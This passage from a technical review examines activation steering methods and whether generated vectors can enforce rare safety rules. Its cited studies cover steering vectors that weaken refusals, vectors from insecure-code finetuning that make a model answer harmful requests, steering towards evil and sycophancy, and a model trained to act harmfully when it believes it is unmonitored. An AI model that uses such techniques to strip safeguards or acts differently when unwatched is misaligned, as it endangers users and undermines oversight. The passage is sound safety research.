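MiniLM was almost as good as CLIP on training concepts, and its weakness appeared only on unseen ones. A network can learn the right output for each training concept if there is any difference between their codes, but to handle a new concept, it needs similar concepts to have similar codes. ModernBERT did badly on both sets, so an ordinary test would have revealed the problem.

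The gap widened more with the poorer encoder, MiniLM, than with CLIP. Measured against *LinEAS*, which uses neither encoder, HyperTransport's gap with MiniLM rose from −0.002 on training concepts to 0.027 on unseen ones, an increase of 0.029. With CLIP, it rose from −0.008 to 0.008, an increase of 0.016.

CLIP has an advantage here because the concepts are visual and it learned from images as well as text. Maiorca and colleagues expect weaker results on concepts that CLIP represents poorly, such as highly technical imagery. For safety rules, the encoder would have to preserve different information, including who may receive the advice and which words an exception applies to.

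### Is underfitting benign?

Maiorca and colleagues argue that when HyperTransport underfits a concept, the failure is benign. The user gets roughly the kind of image they would have got without steering. This seems right for a style. Someone who asks for ukiyo-e and gets an ordinary picture is disappointed but unharmed.

In the same section, they suggest that HyperTransport could steer a model away from unsafe concepts, but the argument doesn't hold for that use. If an operator adds a rule because the unsteered model gives parents dangerous dosage advice, a model that returns to its unsteered behaviour will give that advice again. People tend to write safety rules for cases where they don't trust the default behaviour, so the fallback is likely to be bad.

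The failure might also be harder to notice than a missing style, which is visible in every image. A fluent answer about a child's dose looks normal unless the reader knows the rule. Meanwhile, the operator may have relaxed other precautions because they believed the rule was working.

Maiorca and colleagues present steering as an addition to a model's existing safeguards, which would keep working if the steering failed. An underfitted rule would therefore remove only one safeguard. How much that matters depends on whether the others cover the same cases.

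The claim also assumes that poor interventions are weak, which some of the image results support. With MiniLM, the score for matching the original prompt was 0.430 on training concepts and 0.444 on unseen ones, which is closer to the unsteered score of 0.467.

But an unfamiliar input can instead make the generator steer far too strongly. In one experiment, Maiorca and colleagues trained HyperTransport on images instead of text and then gave it text descriptions of unseen concepts. The concept score was 0.351, compared with the usual 0.280, while the score for matching the original prompt was 0.237, compared with the usual 0.416. Maiorca and colleagues recognize this kind of failure too, and argue that it is at least visible.

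Weak steering in a language model doesn't necessarily restore its normal behaviour either. When Yang and colleagues switched the base prompts from English to other languages, FLAS changed the smaller Gemma's ratings as follows, relative to the unsteered model in the same language:

| Change caused by FLAS (each rating runs from 0 to 2) | English | Other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in concept score | 1.06 | 0.47 |
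| Loss of relevance to the base prompt | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Loss of fluency | 0.15 | 0.28 |

More than half of the intended effect disappeared, but most of the loss of relevance remained, and the loss of fluency nearly doubled. This isn't a test of rare rules, because the base prompts were unfamiliar rather than the instructions. But if a rare rule failed in the same way, users would get answers that were less relevant and less fluent than the unsteered model's and still often broke the rule.

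## What tests on unseen instructions show

In tests, HyperSteer, FLAS and HyperTransport still work on average for instructions or concepts missing from their training data. Measuring the amortization gap also requires interventions fitted to the same unseen concepts, and only HyperTransport's test includes them. The safety tests mostly use instructions the generators had already seen.

### From seen to unseen instructions

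These are the AxBench steering scores for HyperSteer and FLAS, with prompting and ReFT-r1 for comparison:

| Method | 2B model, held-in | 2B model, held-out | 9B model, held-in | 9B model, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyperSteer, instruction only | 0.512 | 0.373 | 0.751 | 0.633 |
| HyperSteer, base prompt appended | 0.547 | 0.480 | 0.842 | 0.760 |
| HyperSteer, cross-attention | 0.742 | 0.608 | 1.091 | 0.934 |
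| FLAS | 1.025 | 1.015 | 1.185 | 1.113 |
| Prompting | 0.731 | 0.762 | 1.075 | 1.091 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.509 | – | 0.630 | – |

HyperSteer's cross-attention variant scored lower on held-out instructions than on held-in ones, by 0.134 (18%) on the smaller model and 0.157 (14%) on the larger one. The prompting scores give a rough check on whether the held-out instructions are simply harder, because in AxBench GPT-4o-mini writes a prompt for each instruction, with no training on the held-in set. Prompting scored slightly higher on the held-out instructions, by 0.031 and 0.016, so most of HyperSteer's drop probably comes from unfamiliarity. However, an instruction that is easy to prompt for could still be hard to steer towards.

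ReFT-r1 is a fair reference for the instruction-only variant, but Sun and colleagues have ReFT-r1 scores only for the held-in instructions. Comparing the variant's held-out scores with these assumes that ReFT-r1 would do equally well on both sets. On that assumption, the variant goes from 0.003 above ReFT-r1 on held-in instructions to 0.136 below it on held-out ones with the smaller model, and from 0.121 above to 0.003 above with the larger model.

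Wu and colleagues compared their early generator, on unseen ordinary instructions, with vectors fitted to those same instructions, and found gaps of 0.094 and 0.164. The comparison doesn't measure how much of each gap comes from the instructions being unseen.

A hypernetwork's score can drop less than another's on held-out instructions and still be lower. Sun and colleagues trained one cross-attention hypernetwork from random weights and another from Gemma's own weights, then tested both on small sets of instructions. The one trained from random weights scored 0.601 on held-in instructions and 0.582 on held-out ones. The one trained from Gemma's weights had a larger drop, from 0.733 to 0.623, but scored higher on both sets.

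FLAS scored high and dropped little on held-out instructions. It lost 0.010 on the smaller model and 0.072 on the larger one, and a version for Qwen3-4B scored 0.960 on held-out instructions. AxBench's held-out list isn't public, so Jin and colleagues set aside 500 instructions at random and used 100 of them for most tests. FLAS and HyperSteer were therefore tested on different held-out instructions, though this probably matters little for the averages. When Jin and colleagues tested FLAS on five groups of 100, the group averages ranged only from 0.994 to 1.023, so the drop of 0.010 on the smaller model could easily be chance.

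The held-out score depends on the instruction. When Jin and colleagues removed the cross-attention that passes the instruction to FLAS, the score on the smaller model fell from 1.015 to 0.109.

It isn't clear why FLAS loses less than HyperSteer on held-out instructions. FLAS has far fewer parameters, and its training stops early if the validation loss stops improving, so it may overfit less to the training instructions. But HyperSteer's smaller versions lost more on held-out instructions than its larger ones. FLAS's lead may also depend on a large training set. When Yang and colleagues trained both generators on 500 instructions and tested them on instructions from that set, FLAS raised the steering score by 0.62 on the smaller model and 0.85 on the larger one, while HyperSteer raised it by 0.58 and 0.91.

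A good steering score doesn't guarantee a sound answer. In one of the FLAS case studies, the instruction is "numerical references or identifiers" and the base prompt is a question about why stars are hard to see from a city. The steered answer includes a count of 181,000 artificial lights, attributed to a US government agency, and a figure of $1,200 for environmental damage. These numbers look invented. The judge still gave the answer 1 for the concept, 2 for relevance and 1 for fluency, so its steering score is 1.2.

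Sun and colleagues present ten sample answers from HyperSteer and label five as full or partial failures. In two of the five, the model answered the base prompt but didn't follow the steering instruction. If that instruction were a safety rule, the failure would be hard to spot, because the user would see an ordinary answer.

### Training on more instructions

Both generators do better on held-out instructions when they train on more instructions. Sun and colleagues trained HyperSteer on between 10 and about 16,000 instructions, and its score on held-out instructions rose roughly with the logarithm of that number. Going from 1,600 to 16,000 instructions therefore helps about as much as going from 160 to 1,600, but requires ten times as many new instructions.

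Jin and colleagues trained FLAS on sets of 9, 500, 1,900, 5,500 and 16,000 instructions. The held-out score rose with each increase and passed the prompting score of 0.762 between 1,900 and 5,500 instructions. It showed no clear sign of levelling off at 16,000.

More data of the same kind may not help much with rare safety rules, because both collections grew by adding ordinary AxBench labels. In the earlier example with 16 conditional prohibitions among 16,000 instructions, a collection ten times as large would have only 160. Sun and colleagues call the limited scope of their instructions a key weakness of their work and suggest adding more complex and difficult ones, perhaps written by people.

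Neither group fitted vectors to the held-out instructions, so the scaling results don't show how the amortization gap itself changed.

### Generated and fitted maps for the same concepts

The closest test of the gap is in image generation, where Maiorca and colleagues trained HyperTransport on 610 concepts and tested it on 167 others. They then fitted four other methods from scratch to each of the 167 concepts, using the same layers and 32 sentences per concept.

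*LinEAS* and Linear-AcT fit a multiplier and a shift for each activation dimension, as HyperTransport does. Contrastive activation addition and inference-time intervention (ITI) fit only a shift. ITI takes the direction of its shift from a classifier trained to distinguish activations with the concept from those without it.

Every image gets a concept score, for how well it matches the concept, and a prompt score, for how well it matches the original prompt. The results on the unseen concepts for the two image generators, DMD2 and Nitro-1-PixArt, were:

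| Method | DMD2, concept | DMD2, prompt | Nitro, concept | Nitro, prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.204 | 0.467 | 0.213 | 0.440 |
| Contrastive activation addition | 0.275 | 0.285 | 0.254 | 0.334 |
| ITI | 0.275 | 0.305 | 0.254 | 0.279 |
| Linear-AcT | 0.322 | 0.355 | 0.265 | 0.391 |
| *LinEAS* | 0.278 | 0.431 | 0.264 | 0.398 |
| HyperTransport | 0.280 | 0.416 | 0.266 | 0.390 |
| Prompting | 0.262 | 0.446 | 0.261 | 0.416 |

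On these ordinary visual concepts, HyperTransport is nearly as good as individual fitting with *LinEAS*. Its concept scores are 0.002 higher, and its prompt scores are 0.015 and 0.008 lower.

On DMD2, Linear-AcT's concept score is 0.042 higher than HyperTransport's, but its prompt score is 0.061 lower. Stronger steering usually raises the concept score and lowers the prompt score. Maiorca and colleagues compared the methods only at full strength (λ = 1), so we can't tell which of the two would have the higher concept score at equal prompt scores.

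On DMD2, the model used in the earlier comparison with training concepts, HyperTransport's gap in concept score against *LinEAS* was 0.013 larger on unseen concepts. On Nitro, it was only 0.005 larger. Against Linear-AcT, the increases were 0.016 and 0.006. These increases are small, but *LinEAS* itself improved the concept score on unseen concepts by only 0.074 for DMD2 and 0.051 for Nitro, so HyperTransport lost about 18% and 10% of that improvement because the concepts were unfamiliar. The gap in prompt score shrank on both models, so some of this loss is probably just weaker steering.

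CLIP both encodes the concept for HyperTransport and scores the images, which is a reason for caution. If CLIP misrepresented a concept, HyperTransport might produce the wrong map and still score well, because the same mistake would affect the scoring.

Human judges could catch such errors, but the user study compared HyperTransport only with prompting. The 19 judges expressed a preference in 135 of 285 pairs of images, choosing HyperTransport's image in 95. But they judged only 42% of HyperTransport's images faithful to the original prompt, compared with 55% for prompting. In one published failure, steering towards a "cosmic aesthetic" removed the microscope the prompt had asked for.

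#### Fitting to one example

As mentioned earlier, *LinEAS* overfits when it has only one sentence per concept. On DMD2, the scores with 32 sentences and with one were:

| Method | Concept, 32 sentences | Concept, 1 sentence | Prompt, 32 sentences | Prompt, 1 sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *LinEAS* | 0.278 | 0.307 | 0.431 | 0.328 |
| Linear-AcT | 0.322 | 0.296 | 0.355 | 0.358 |
| ITI | 0.275 | 0.207 | 0.305 | 0.459 |
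| HyperTransport | 0.280 | 0.251 | 0.416 | 0.441 |

Maiorca and colleagues had a language model write each sentence by combining the concept with a randomly chosen topic, which may explain the overfitting. A fitting method given only one sentence, such as one about a lighthouse in the style of Monet, can't determine whether the target is Monet or lighthouses. HyperTransport has trained on 610 other concepts, so it may have learned to ignore the topic.

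HyperTransport's concept score falls by about 10%, but that drop equals 38% of its improvement over no steering. The *LinEAS* map fitted to 32 sentences is a better reference than the overfitted one. Against it, HyperTransport with one sentence has a gap of 0.027 in concept score and −0.010 in prompt score.

An operator who has seen only one example of a new problem might face a similar choice between a generated vector, which could be too weak, and a fitted one, which could pick up irrelevant details of the example. If so, writing more examples and fitting a vector to those may be better than either.

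### Safety traits from the training data

UniSteer's tests are the closest of any generator's to safety. Shi and colleagues steered three language models towards evil, sycophancy and hallucination, and GPT-4.1-mini rated how strongly each answer showed the trait, from 0 to 100. The average ratings were:

| Model | No steering | Best fitted method | UniSteer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 19.4 | 67.3 | 72.0 |
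| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 4.1 | 54.7 | 77.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.1 | 80.7 | 81.8 |

UniSteer beat every individually fitted method on all three models, so the measured gap is negative. But all three traits were in its training data, so this was a test on instructions seen in training. The averages also leave out answers with a coherence rating of 40 or below, so an intervention could produce a lot of gibberish and still score well. And the test gives higher scores for making a model worse, so it doesn't show that UniSteer could stop a model from being sycophantic, let alone enforce a rule with exceptions.

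TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that often draw false answers, is the one steering benchmark that Shi and colleagues kept entirely out of training. UniSteer increased the share of answers that were both truthful and informative on all three models, for example from 85.9% to 90.8% on Qwen2.5-7B. A fitted method outperformed UniSteer by 4.5 points on Llama and 2.5 on the smaller Qwen. Even in this test, only the questions were new, because the training data included truthfulness as a trait.

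On ten AxBench instructions, UniSteer scored 0.74 and 0.68 on the Qwen models, against 0.56 and 0.60 for the best fitted method. On Llama, it scored 0.36 against 0.42. UniSteer's training data included a random subset of the AxBench corpus, and Shi and colleagues don't report separate scores for instructions inside and outside that subset, so these scores can't count as held-out results.

RECAST is more like an operator's list of rules. Each prompt has several requirements, and an answer succeeds only if it meets all those a program can check. With up to ten requirements, UniSteer raised the success rate from 5.6% to 6.8% on Llama, from 5.0% to 6.6% on the smaller Qwen model and from 10.4% to 13.1% on the larger one. It did better than the fitted methods on all three models, but around nine in ten answers still broke at least one requirement. UniSteer was also trained on RECAST examples,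 so its training covered the same kinds of requirements, even where the combination was new.

### Unfamiliar base prompts

The test in which Yang and colleagues switched the base prompts from English to four other languages is part of SteerScope, their suite for evaluating steering methods. They measure retention, the average gain in steering score in those languages divided by the gain in English:

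| Method | Retention, 2B model | Retention, 9B model |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 100% | 95% |
| ReFT-r1 | 66% | 61% |
| HyperSteer | 57% | 76% |
| RePS | 57% | 76% |
| DiffMean | 46% | 88% |
| FLAS | 43% | 70% |

RePS fits an intervention to each instruction by training the model to prefer some responses over others. HyperSteer kept as large a share of its gain as RePS did on both models, and FLAS's share was close to DiffMean's on the smaller model. Sharing one network across instructions therefore didn't make HyperSteer or FLAS lose an unusually large share of their gains.

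On the smaller model, though, FLAS lost its advantage over ReFT-r1 when the prompts were in other languages. Its gain was 0.166 larger than ReFT-r1's with English prompts but 0.034 smaller with the other languages. On the larger model, its advantage shrank only from 0.279 to 0.245.

The two generators also failed in different ways on the smaller model. FLAS lost more than half of its gain in concept score. HyperSteer kept its gain, at 0.80 compared with 0.79 in English, but its loss of relevance rose from 0.34 to 0.72 and its loss of fluency from 0.16 to 0.45. If the instruction were a safety rule, FLAS's failures would more often be violations of the rule, while HyperSteer's would more often be unhelpful or garbled answers.

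The generators had seen all the instructions in training, so these tests don't show how they handle unfamiliar ones. HyperSteer's instruction-only variant would produce the same vector for a Korean prompt as for an English one, so any drop in performance would come from how the steered model responds to that vector. The versions that Yang and colleagues tested also use the base prompt, so their interventions can get worse when the prompt is in another language.

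#### What the safety metrics measure

SteerScope has five safety metrics. Two use JailbreakBench to measure how often the steered model gives unsafe answers to harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones. Two use BBQ, a set of questions about social groups, to measure bias when the question contains enough information to answer it and when it doesn't. The fifth is accuracy on TruthfulQA.

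All five measure side effects of steering towards ordinary AxBench instructions. For example, they could show whether steering a model to mention rental services also makes it easier to jailbreak. A generator could do well on all five and still be unable to enforce a safety rule.

Prompting has an advantage over steering when all eleven side effects have equal weight, but that advantage is less certain for someone who cares mainly about one or two of them. When Yang and colleagues drew random weights concentrated on a few metrics, at least one other method had a stronger effect than prompting and did less damage in about 11% of draws on the smaller model and 8% on the larger one. They also plot the results for each metric over a range of steering strengths.

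The methods' ranking by how much they increased false refusals had little in common with their rankings on most other metrics, and was sometimes closer to the reverse. A generator's overall score is therefore a poor predictor of whether it will make a model refuse harmless requests, so false refusals need separate attention.

### What random splits leave out

A random split gives the test set roughly the same mixture of instructions as the training set, so rare kinds of instruction are also rare in the test set and may be missing. With the same 16 prohibitions among 16,000 instructions, a random test set of 500 would have about a 60% chance of containing none of them. For a set of 100, like the one Jin and colleagues used for FLAS, the chance would be about 90%.

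The ten held-out instructions in HyperSteer's smaller test set include references to Java interfaces, legal terminology, employment contracts, mathematical notation and proper nouns. None of the ten is about safety, and a collection of 16,000 similar labels probably has close matches for most of them.

Maiorca and colleagues also made sure that all ten of their categories, such as art techniques and historical periods, appeared in both the training and test sets. This makes the comparison fairer, but it means they never tested HyperTransport on a category absent from its training set. For each concept, they calculated the distances to all the others in CLIP's representation. The distances were distributed almost identically in both sets, which confirms how similar the sets are.

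Maiorca and colleagues don't report scores by distance from the training concepts. A test concept's average distance from them is a reasonable measure of unfamiliarity, since it correlates at 0.80 with the distance to the nearest one. On DMD2, HyperTransport's concept scores vary less across unseen concepts than those of *LinEAS* (standard deviations of 0.036 and 0.044), so there is no sign of widespread failure. But a few failures would be easy to miss, because HyperTransport's average score would fall by only about 0.002 if it had no effect on five of the 167 concepts.

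AxBench also uses everyday base prompts, which would almost never trigger a rule about gas leaks or children's medicine. A generator that ignored such a rule would therefore usually seem to work.

The table shows what each test covers:

| Test | Unseen instructions? | Fitted to the same instructions? | Safety instructions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues' early generator | Yes | Yes | No |
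| HyperSteer and FLAS on AxBench | Yes | No | No |
| HyperTransport | Yes | Yes | No |
| UniSteer on evil, sycophancy and hallucination | No | Yes | Broad traits only |
| SteerScope's language test | No | Yes | No |
| SteerScope's safety metrics | No | Yes | No, only side effects on safety |

No test has a "yes" in all three columns. The papers on HyperSteer, FLAS, UniSteer, HyperTransport and SteerScope don't compare generated interventions with individually fitted ones on unseen safety instructions, rare or common. They also don't report how the gap between the two changes as instructions get further from the training data, even for ordinary topics and styles.

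## Safety instructions that are hard to steer even with individual fitting

When even the best vector fails on a safety rule, most of the generated vector's loss is an approximation gap. Tests of individually fitted vectors give a rough idea of how often this happens, but a fitted vector can also fail because the fitting method missed a better one.

### How often fitted vectors push the wrong way

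*Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) tested vectors on a range of behaviours and found that their effect depended heavily on the input. For several behaviours, reasonable changes to the prompt made a vector unreliable. Some of the apparent effect also came from spurious biases, such as a model's tendency to answer "A" rather than "B".

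The master's thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* follows up this work by testing 36 behaviours on Llama 2 7B. Some concern safety, such as a willingness to manipulate people to reach a goal. The test for each behaviour is a set of questions with two answers. For example, one question offers the model $10 now or $100 after a week, and choosing the $10 counts as the target behaviour, a preference for immediate rewards. Each vector is the average activation difference over 250 questions, and the test uses 500 others.

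The thesis measures the effect on the target answer's logit, the model's raw score for that token, minus the other answer's logit. Raising this difference by 2 multiplies the odds of the target answer by about 7. The vectors raised it on average, but on about a third of the test questions they lowered it, so the target answer became less likely. The share of such questions ranged from 3% to 50%, depending on the behaviour. A vector with no consistent effect would score about 50%. (These are changes in probability, so the model's actual answer may often have stayed the same.)

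More examples would probably not have helped much. For most behaviours, a vector fitted to 150 examples had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with one fitted to 500. Rewriting the training prompts didn't help either. The thesis compares seven prompt formats, some with an instruction or worked examples. Different formats produced quite different vectors, with cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86, but the vectors tended to succeed and fail on the same behaviours. With every format, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on between 29% and 43% of test questions.

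### Predicting which behaviours will steer

Steering works better when the activation differences for individual pairs of examples point in similar directions. Otherwise, they partly cancel out when averaged into the steering vector. For the most steerable behaviours in the thesis, the individual differences were about twice as long as their average, compared with more than four times as long for the least steerable. If all the differences for a behaviour had the same length, their average cosine with the steering vector would be about 0.5 for the most steerable behaviours and less than 0.25 for the least steerable.

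Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, tested several such predictors on six newer models and 38 datasets, seven of them about safety. The best was a signal-to-noise ratio:

ratio = (length of the average difference)² / (variance of the positive activations + variance of the negative activations)

Each variance is summed over all dimensions. If the average difference has length 2 and each variance is 1, the ratio is 4 / 2 = 2. If each variance is 4, the ratio falls to 0.5. Across datasets and layers, the ratio had a correlation of 0.76 with steerability, so it accounts for about 58% of the variation. The correlation was still 0.74 after Bhattarai and Alhanai controlled for differences between datasets. They used multiple-choice questions and vectors made from average differences, as the thesis did, so the result may not carry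 over to vectors optimized by gradient descent.

In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) instead predicts steering success from the model's output. The method applies the model's final output step directly to the activation at an intermediate layer, skipping all later layers. The predictor, called linear accessibility, is the share of prompts for which this gives the correct next token. It requires no training.

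Billa tested the predictor on pairs of concepts such as Europe and Asia or metal and wood, with the same prompt templates and similar numbers of examples for both concepts in a pair. On five models, a pair's highest linear accessibility at any layer correlated with its largest steering effect at 0.86 to 0.91. Part of this correlation comes from pairs that score about zero on both measures. Without the low-scoring pairs, the correlation was about 0.5 on two of the smaller models and above 0.8 on the other three.

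The prediction also depends on comparing similar tasks. The correlation was only 0.18 and not statistically significant across concepts with different prompt formats and numbers of possible answers, and safety rules differ from one another at least that much.

For the pair "dangerous" and "safe", linear accessibility on Gemma-2-2B was zero, and the best vector raised the target word's probability by only 0.001, compared with 0.198 for Europe and Asia. Linear accessibility is low on prompts the model gets wrong, and the model may not have completed these prompts with the expected word, so the result doesn't show that it has no usable representation of danger.

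Billa distinguishes three cases. If even a small trained network can't recover the answer from the activations at a layer, the model hasn't represented it there, and no steering method should work at that layer. If the trained network can recover the answer but the shortcut can't, the information is present in a form that average-difference vectors can't use. On geography questions, for example, the trained network was right every time and the shortcut 28% of the time. If the shortcut works, steering usually does too.

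Billa also grouped the individual prompts on which the model did not give the target answer:

| Type of failure | Share of failures | Billa's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The activation points away from the steering direction | 30–90% | The model doesn't know the concept for this prompt |
| The activation looks the same as in successful cases | 10–35% | The right token came second to fifth |
| Small changes to the activation have large effects | 10–27% | The representation is unstable at this layer |
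| The activation hardly responds to changes | About 10% | The model isn't processing the prompt properly |

If Billa's explanation is right, the first type would persist whether the vector was generated or fitted. The third might disappear at another layer. HyperSteer always adds its vector at the same layer, so if that layer is a poor choice for some rule, the resulting loss is an approximation gap.

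### A bad fit or no good vector?

The thesis concludes that some behaviours are too complex for any constant vector to control reliably. All seven prompt formats succeeded and failed on much the same behaviours, which fits this explanation. But every format was used to compute an average difference, so they may all have missed a better vector.

Bhattarai and Alhanai's artificial data show how this can happen. They generated activations by adding a known target direction to a random mixture of other features, and computed the average difference as usual. The signal-to-noise ratio correlated at 0.91 with how closely this average difference matched the target direction. A good direction always exists in this experiment, so a poor match is a failure of fitting. With a real language model, nobody knows the true direction, and a low ratio could mean either that the fit is poor or that no good vector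 exists.

Vectors optimized by gradient descent sometimes work where average-difference vectors fail. *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* describes a test of optimized vectors on a model trained to choose harmful actions when a prompt implied that nobody was monitoring it. The experimenters could fit vectors only to prompts on which the model behaved well. Other researchers had earlier tried an average-difference vector under the same restriction, but the model chose harmful actions whether they added or subtracted it.

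Each new vector was optimized on a single prompt. Subtracting the best one turned 83.4% of the harmful choices into harmless ones but left about one in six harmful. Adding it turned 93.4% of the harmless choices into harmful ones. A usable direction therefore existed that averaging had not found.

The results varied widely with the training example. In a second experiment, on refusals, the best of 24 vectors changed the model's behaviour on 96.9% of test requests, but only three exceeded 70%. An operator with one example of a new problem can't count on getting one of those three. The top figure also overstates how well the method would work in practice, because the best vector was picked after seeing the test results. On another model, the experimenters chose the settings for a single vector by checking its outputs on a handful of validation requests, and it reached 93.1% on the test set.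 A few examples for checking a vector may therefore help as much as more examples for fitting it.

A vector fitted to one unlucky example would be a poor reference fit, and an average difference might be too, even with many examples. Both experiments also concern broad behaviours that the model already had. They don't show that one example would be enough for a rule with exceptions, since a single example can't show where the rule stops applying.

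### Side effects on safety

A vector can produce its intended behaviour and still make the model less safe in other ways. SteerScope measures the side effects of steering towards ordinary instructions. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) instead steered three language models towards safety-related targets, using five fitting methods. They tried to reduce bias and hallucination, and to remove refusals to see how robust those refusals are. They then tested the steered models on 18 datasets covering nine aspects of safety.

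Even the intended effects were often weak. Siu and colleagues measure effectiveness as a share of the possible improvement, so raising a score from 80% to 84% counts as 20%. No method reached 20% on bias, perhaps because the models already scored well. They also tested steering against one kind of hallucination, claims with no support in the context or the training data. Steering had almost no effect on Gemma and Qwen, but two methods improved Llama's accuracy by about half.

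The side effects were hard to predict. Vectors meant to reduce hallucination shifted Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right. Steering made social behaviours such as sycophancy worse by up to 76%, while reasoning scores barely changed. A vector that enforces one safety rule could therefore weaken others, and a test of that rule alone would not detect this.

Such effects may depend on the particular steering direction, rather than arising from any change to the activations. When Siu and colleagues steered Llama away from unsupported claims, one method also reduced contradictions of the given context, while another increased them. However, the two methods also changed activations at different tokens, which could also explain the difference.

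Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, provide a more controlled comparison. Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour that appears after training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code. Cao and colleagues finetuned a copy of Qwen3.5-27B on insecure code and computed the average difference between its activations and the original model's. They added this vector to the original model and tested it on two sets of harmful requests. They then did the same with a vector from finetuning on secure code, at the same layers and with the same coefficient. The table shows how often the model gave a coherent harmful answer:

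| Model | First set (313 requests) | Second set (300 requests) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 0% |
| With the insecure-code vector | 23.3% | 35.3% |
| With the secure-code vector | 0% | 0% |

With the secure-code vector, all but one of the 613 answers were coherent, so incoherent answers don't explain the zeros. Steering at these layers doesn't by itself make this model unsafe, and most of the harm seems to come from what the insecure-code vector represents. However, the control is weakened because Cao and colleagues didn't scale the two vectors to the same length, so the secure-code vector may have been a smaller change.

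Steering itself can cause harm. Cao and colleagues cite Korznikov and others, who found that even random vectors can weaken refusals. Steering too strongly also makes a model's answers incoherent. When Cao and colleagues increased the coefficient of the insecure-code vector from 1 to 2.5, in a test at other layers, coherent harmful answers rose from 0.3% to 37.4%. At 5, the strongest setting, they fell to zero because only four of the 313 answers were still coherent, so counting only harmful answers would make this setting look safe.

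### Why conditional rules suit a constant vector badly

Suppose a model refuses a request whenever its internal refusal score is above zero, and a steering vector raises that score by the same amount for every request. An operator wants to enforce the rule against giving dosage advice for children, except to clinicians. The scores are invented, and the last column uses a method described below.

| Request | No steering | Constant vector | Vector with a gate |
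|---|---|---|---|
| A parent asks for a child's dose | −2 | 1 | 0.7 |
| A clinician asks for a child's dose | −1 | 2 | −0.7 |
| A parent asks how to store the medicine | −4 | −1 | −3.7 |

The constant vector adds 3 to every score, which makes the model refuse the parent's question about doses but still answer the question about storage. A constant vector can therefore sometimes separate similar requests, but it can't change the order of their scores. The clinician's request starts out closest to refusal, perhaps because of its technical wording, so any constant vector strong enough to block the parent's request also blocks the clinician's.

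In a real model, the same vector can affect different requests by different amounts, so a constant vector might happen to work for some conditional rules, but the evidence on refusal isn't encouraging. Siu and colleagues didn't test vectors that add refusal, because earlier studies had found that such vectors make a model refuse everything. An operator who tested one only on forbidden requests would miss this problem.

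#### Making the strength depend on the input

Conditional steering applies a vector only when the input seems to need it. In the version Siu and colleagues tested, the program steers only if the prompt's activations are similar enough to a stored vector. This usually reduced side effects without making the steering less effective. For bias, however, it steered too often, because the prompts resembled the harmless ones used to set the threshold. Some side effects also remained. When Llama was conditionally steered against hallucination, it was more biased and partly willing to answer harmful requests.

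Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, replace the on-off decision with a gate, a number g between 0 and 1 that the program computes for each token at each steered layer. For an ordinary steering vector, the new activation is

h + g(h) · αv

The gate, g, is a simple classifier's estimate of the probability that an activation needs steering. The experimenters train the classifier on activations from texts that need steering and texts that don't. In the invented example, the gate is 0.9 for the parent's question about doses and 0.1 for the other two requests. This gives the scores in the last column, and all three requests get the right response.

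Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues tested the method, DSAS, on reducing toxic language, with just 32 toxic sentences and 32 harmless ones for the classifier. They compared methods at settings that kept general performance within fixed limits: at most a 5% rise in perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts ordinary text, and at most a 3% drop on a broad knowledge test. The toxicity scores, in percent, were:

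| Method | Qwen 2.5 (1.5B) | Gemma 2 (2B) | Qwen 2.5 (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 25.5 | 18.5 | 29.4 |
| Contrastive activation addition | 13.7 | 4.5 | 14.2 |
| The same with DSAS | 8.6 | 3.5 | 9.8 |
| *LinEAS* | 9.8 | 6.5 | 15.6 |
| The same with DSAS | 4.0 | 2.3 | 12.8 |

The gate helped in every case. It leaves harmless text mostly alone, so the operator can use a stronger vector on the rest with less damage.

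Another experiment used bananas as a harmless substitute for a forbidden topic. The vectors were meant to move the model from sentences about bananas towards refusals. Without a gate, contrastive activation addition turned the opening of a story about an old man into a passage about programming. With the gate, the story continued normally. In the published example about a monkey that eats bananas, the gate correctly activated, but none of the three gated methods produced a refusal. One wrote about cheese instead and another about apples.

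Bananas and toxicity are also easier to detect than an exception to a rule. The classifier works only if a straight boundary can separate the activations of the two kinds of text, and the experimenters trained it on the average activation of each sentence. For the dosage rule, it would have to detect that the user now asking about a dose mentioned being a nurse several messages ago. The training texts to leave alone would also have to include clinicians asking for children's doses. If they covered only other topics, the classifier would learn only to detect questions about doses.

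If FLAS or HyperSteer's cross-attention variant learned to act as a gate, the approximation gap on conditional rules would shrink. But the amortization gap could widen, because the generator would have to infer the exception from the rule's wording, without the examples that DSAS uses to train its gate.

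## How to detect a gap on rare instructions

An operator who has examples of a rule can measure the amortization gap fairly directly by optimizing the generated vector further and checking how much it improves. With only the rule's wording, the operator must rely on warning signs, which take less work to check but can miss a failure. Learning whether generators fail on rare rules in general requires a test set with enough of them.

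### The refit test

For a generator that outputs one vector per instruction, the test has six steps:

1. Generate a vector v₀ from the instruction.
2. Collect base prompts that trigger the instruction, and near misses that shouldn't, each with a good response. Divide them into a fitting set, a validation set and a test set.
3. Multiply v₀ by a range of factors and keep the version with the lowest validation loss.
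4. Starting from v₀, adjust the vector by gradient descent on the fitting set, with the language model frozen. Keep the version with the lowest validation loss.
5. Repeat step 4 from a vector of zeros.
6. Of all these vectors, take the one with the lowest validation loss as the reference fit. The measured gap is v₀'s loss on the test set minus the reference fit's.

In an invented example, the generated vector has a test loss of 2.20. Rescaling it lowers the loss to 2.12, refining it lowers the loss to 1.95, and a vector fitted from zero reaches 2.00. The measured gap is the difference between the generated and refined vectors, 0.25. Rescaling alone removes 0.08, so about a third of the gap comes from steering at the wrong strength and the rest from the vector's direction.

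The three sets need to be separate, so if someone wrote ten variants of one question about paracetamol, all ten belong in the same set. Zhang and colleagues could retrain their encoder on the test images they scored because they wanted the best q for those images. A steering vector has to work on new base prompts, so scoring the refit on the prompts used to fit it would make the gap look too large.

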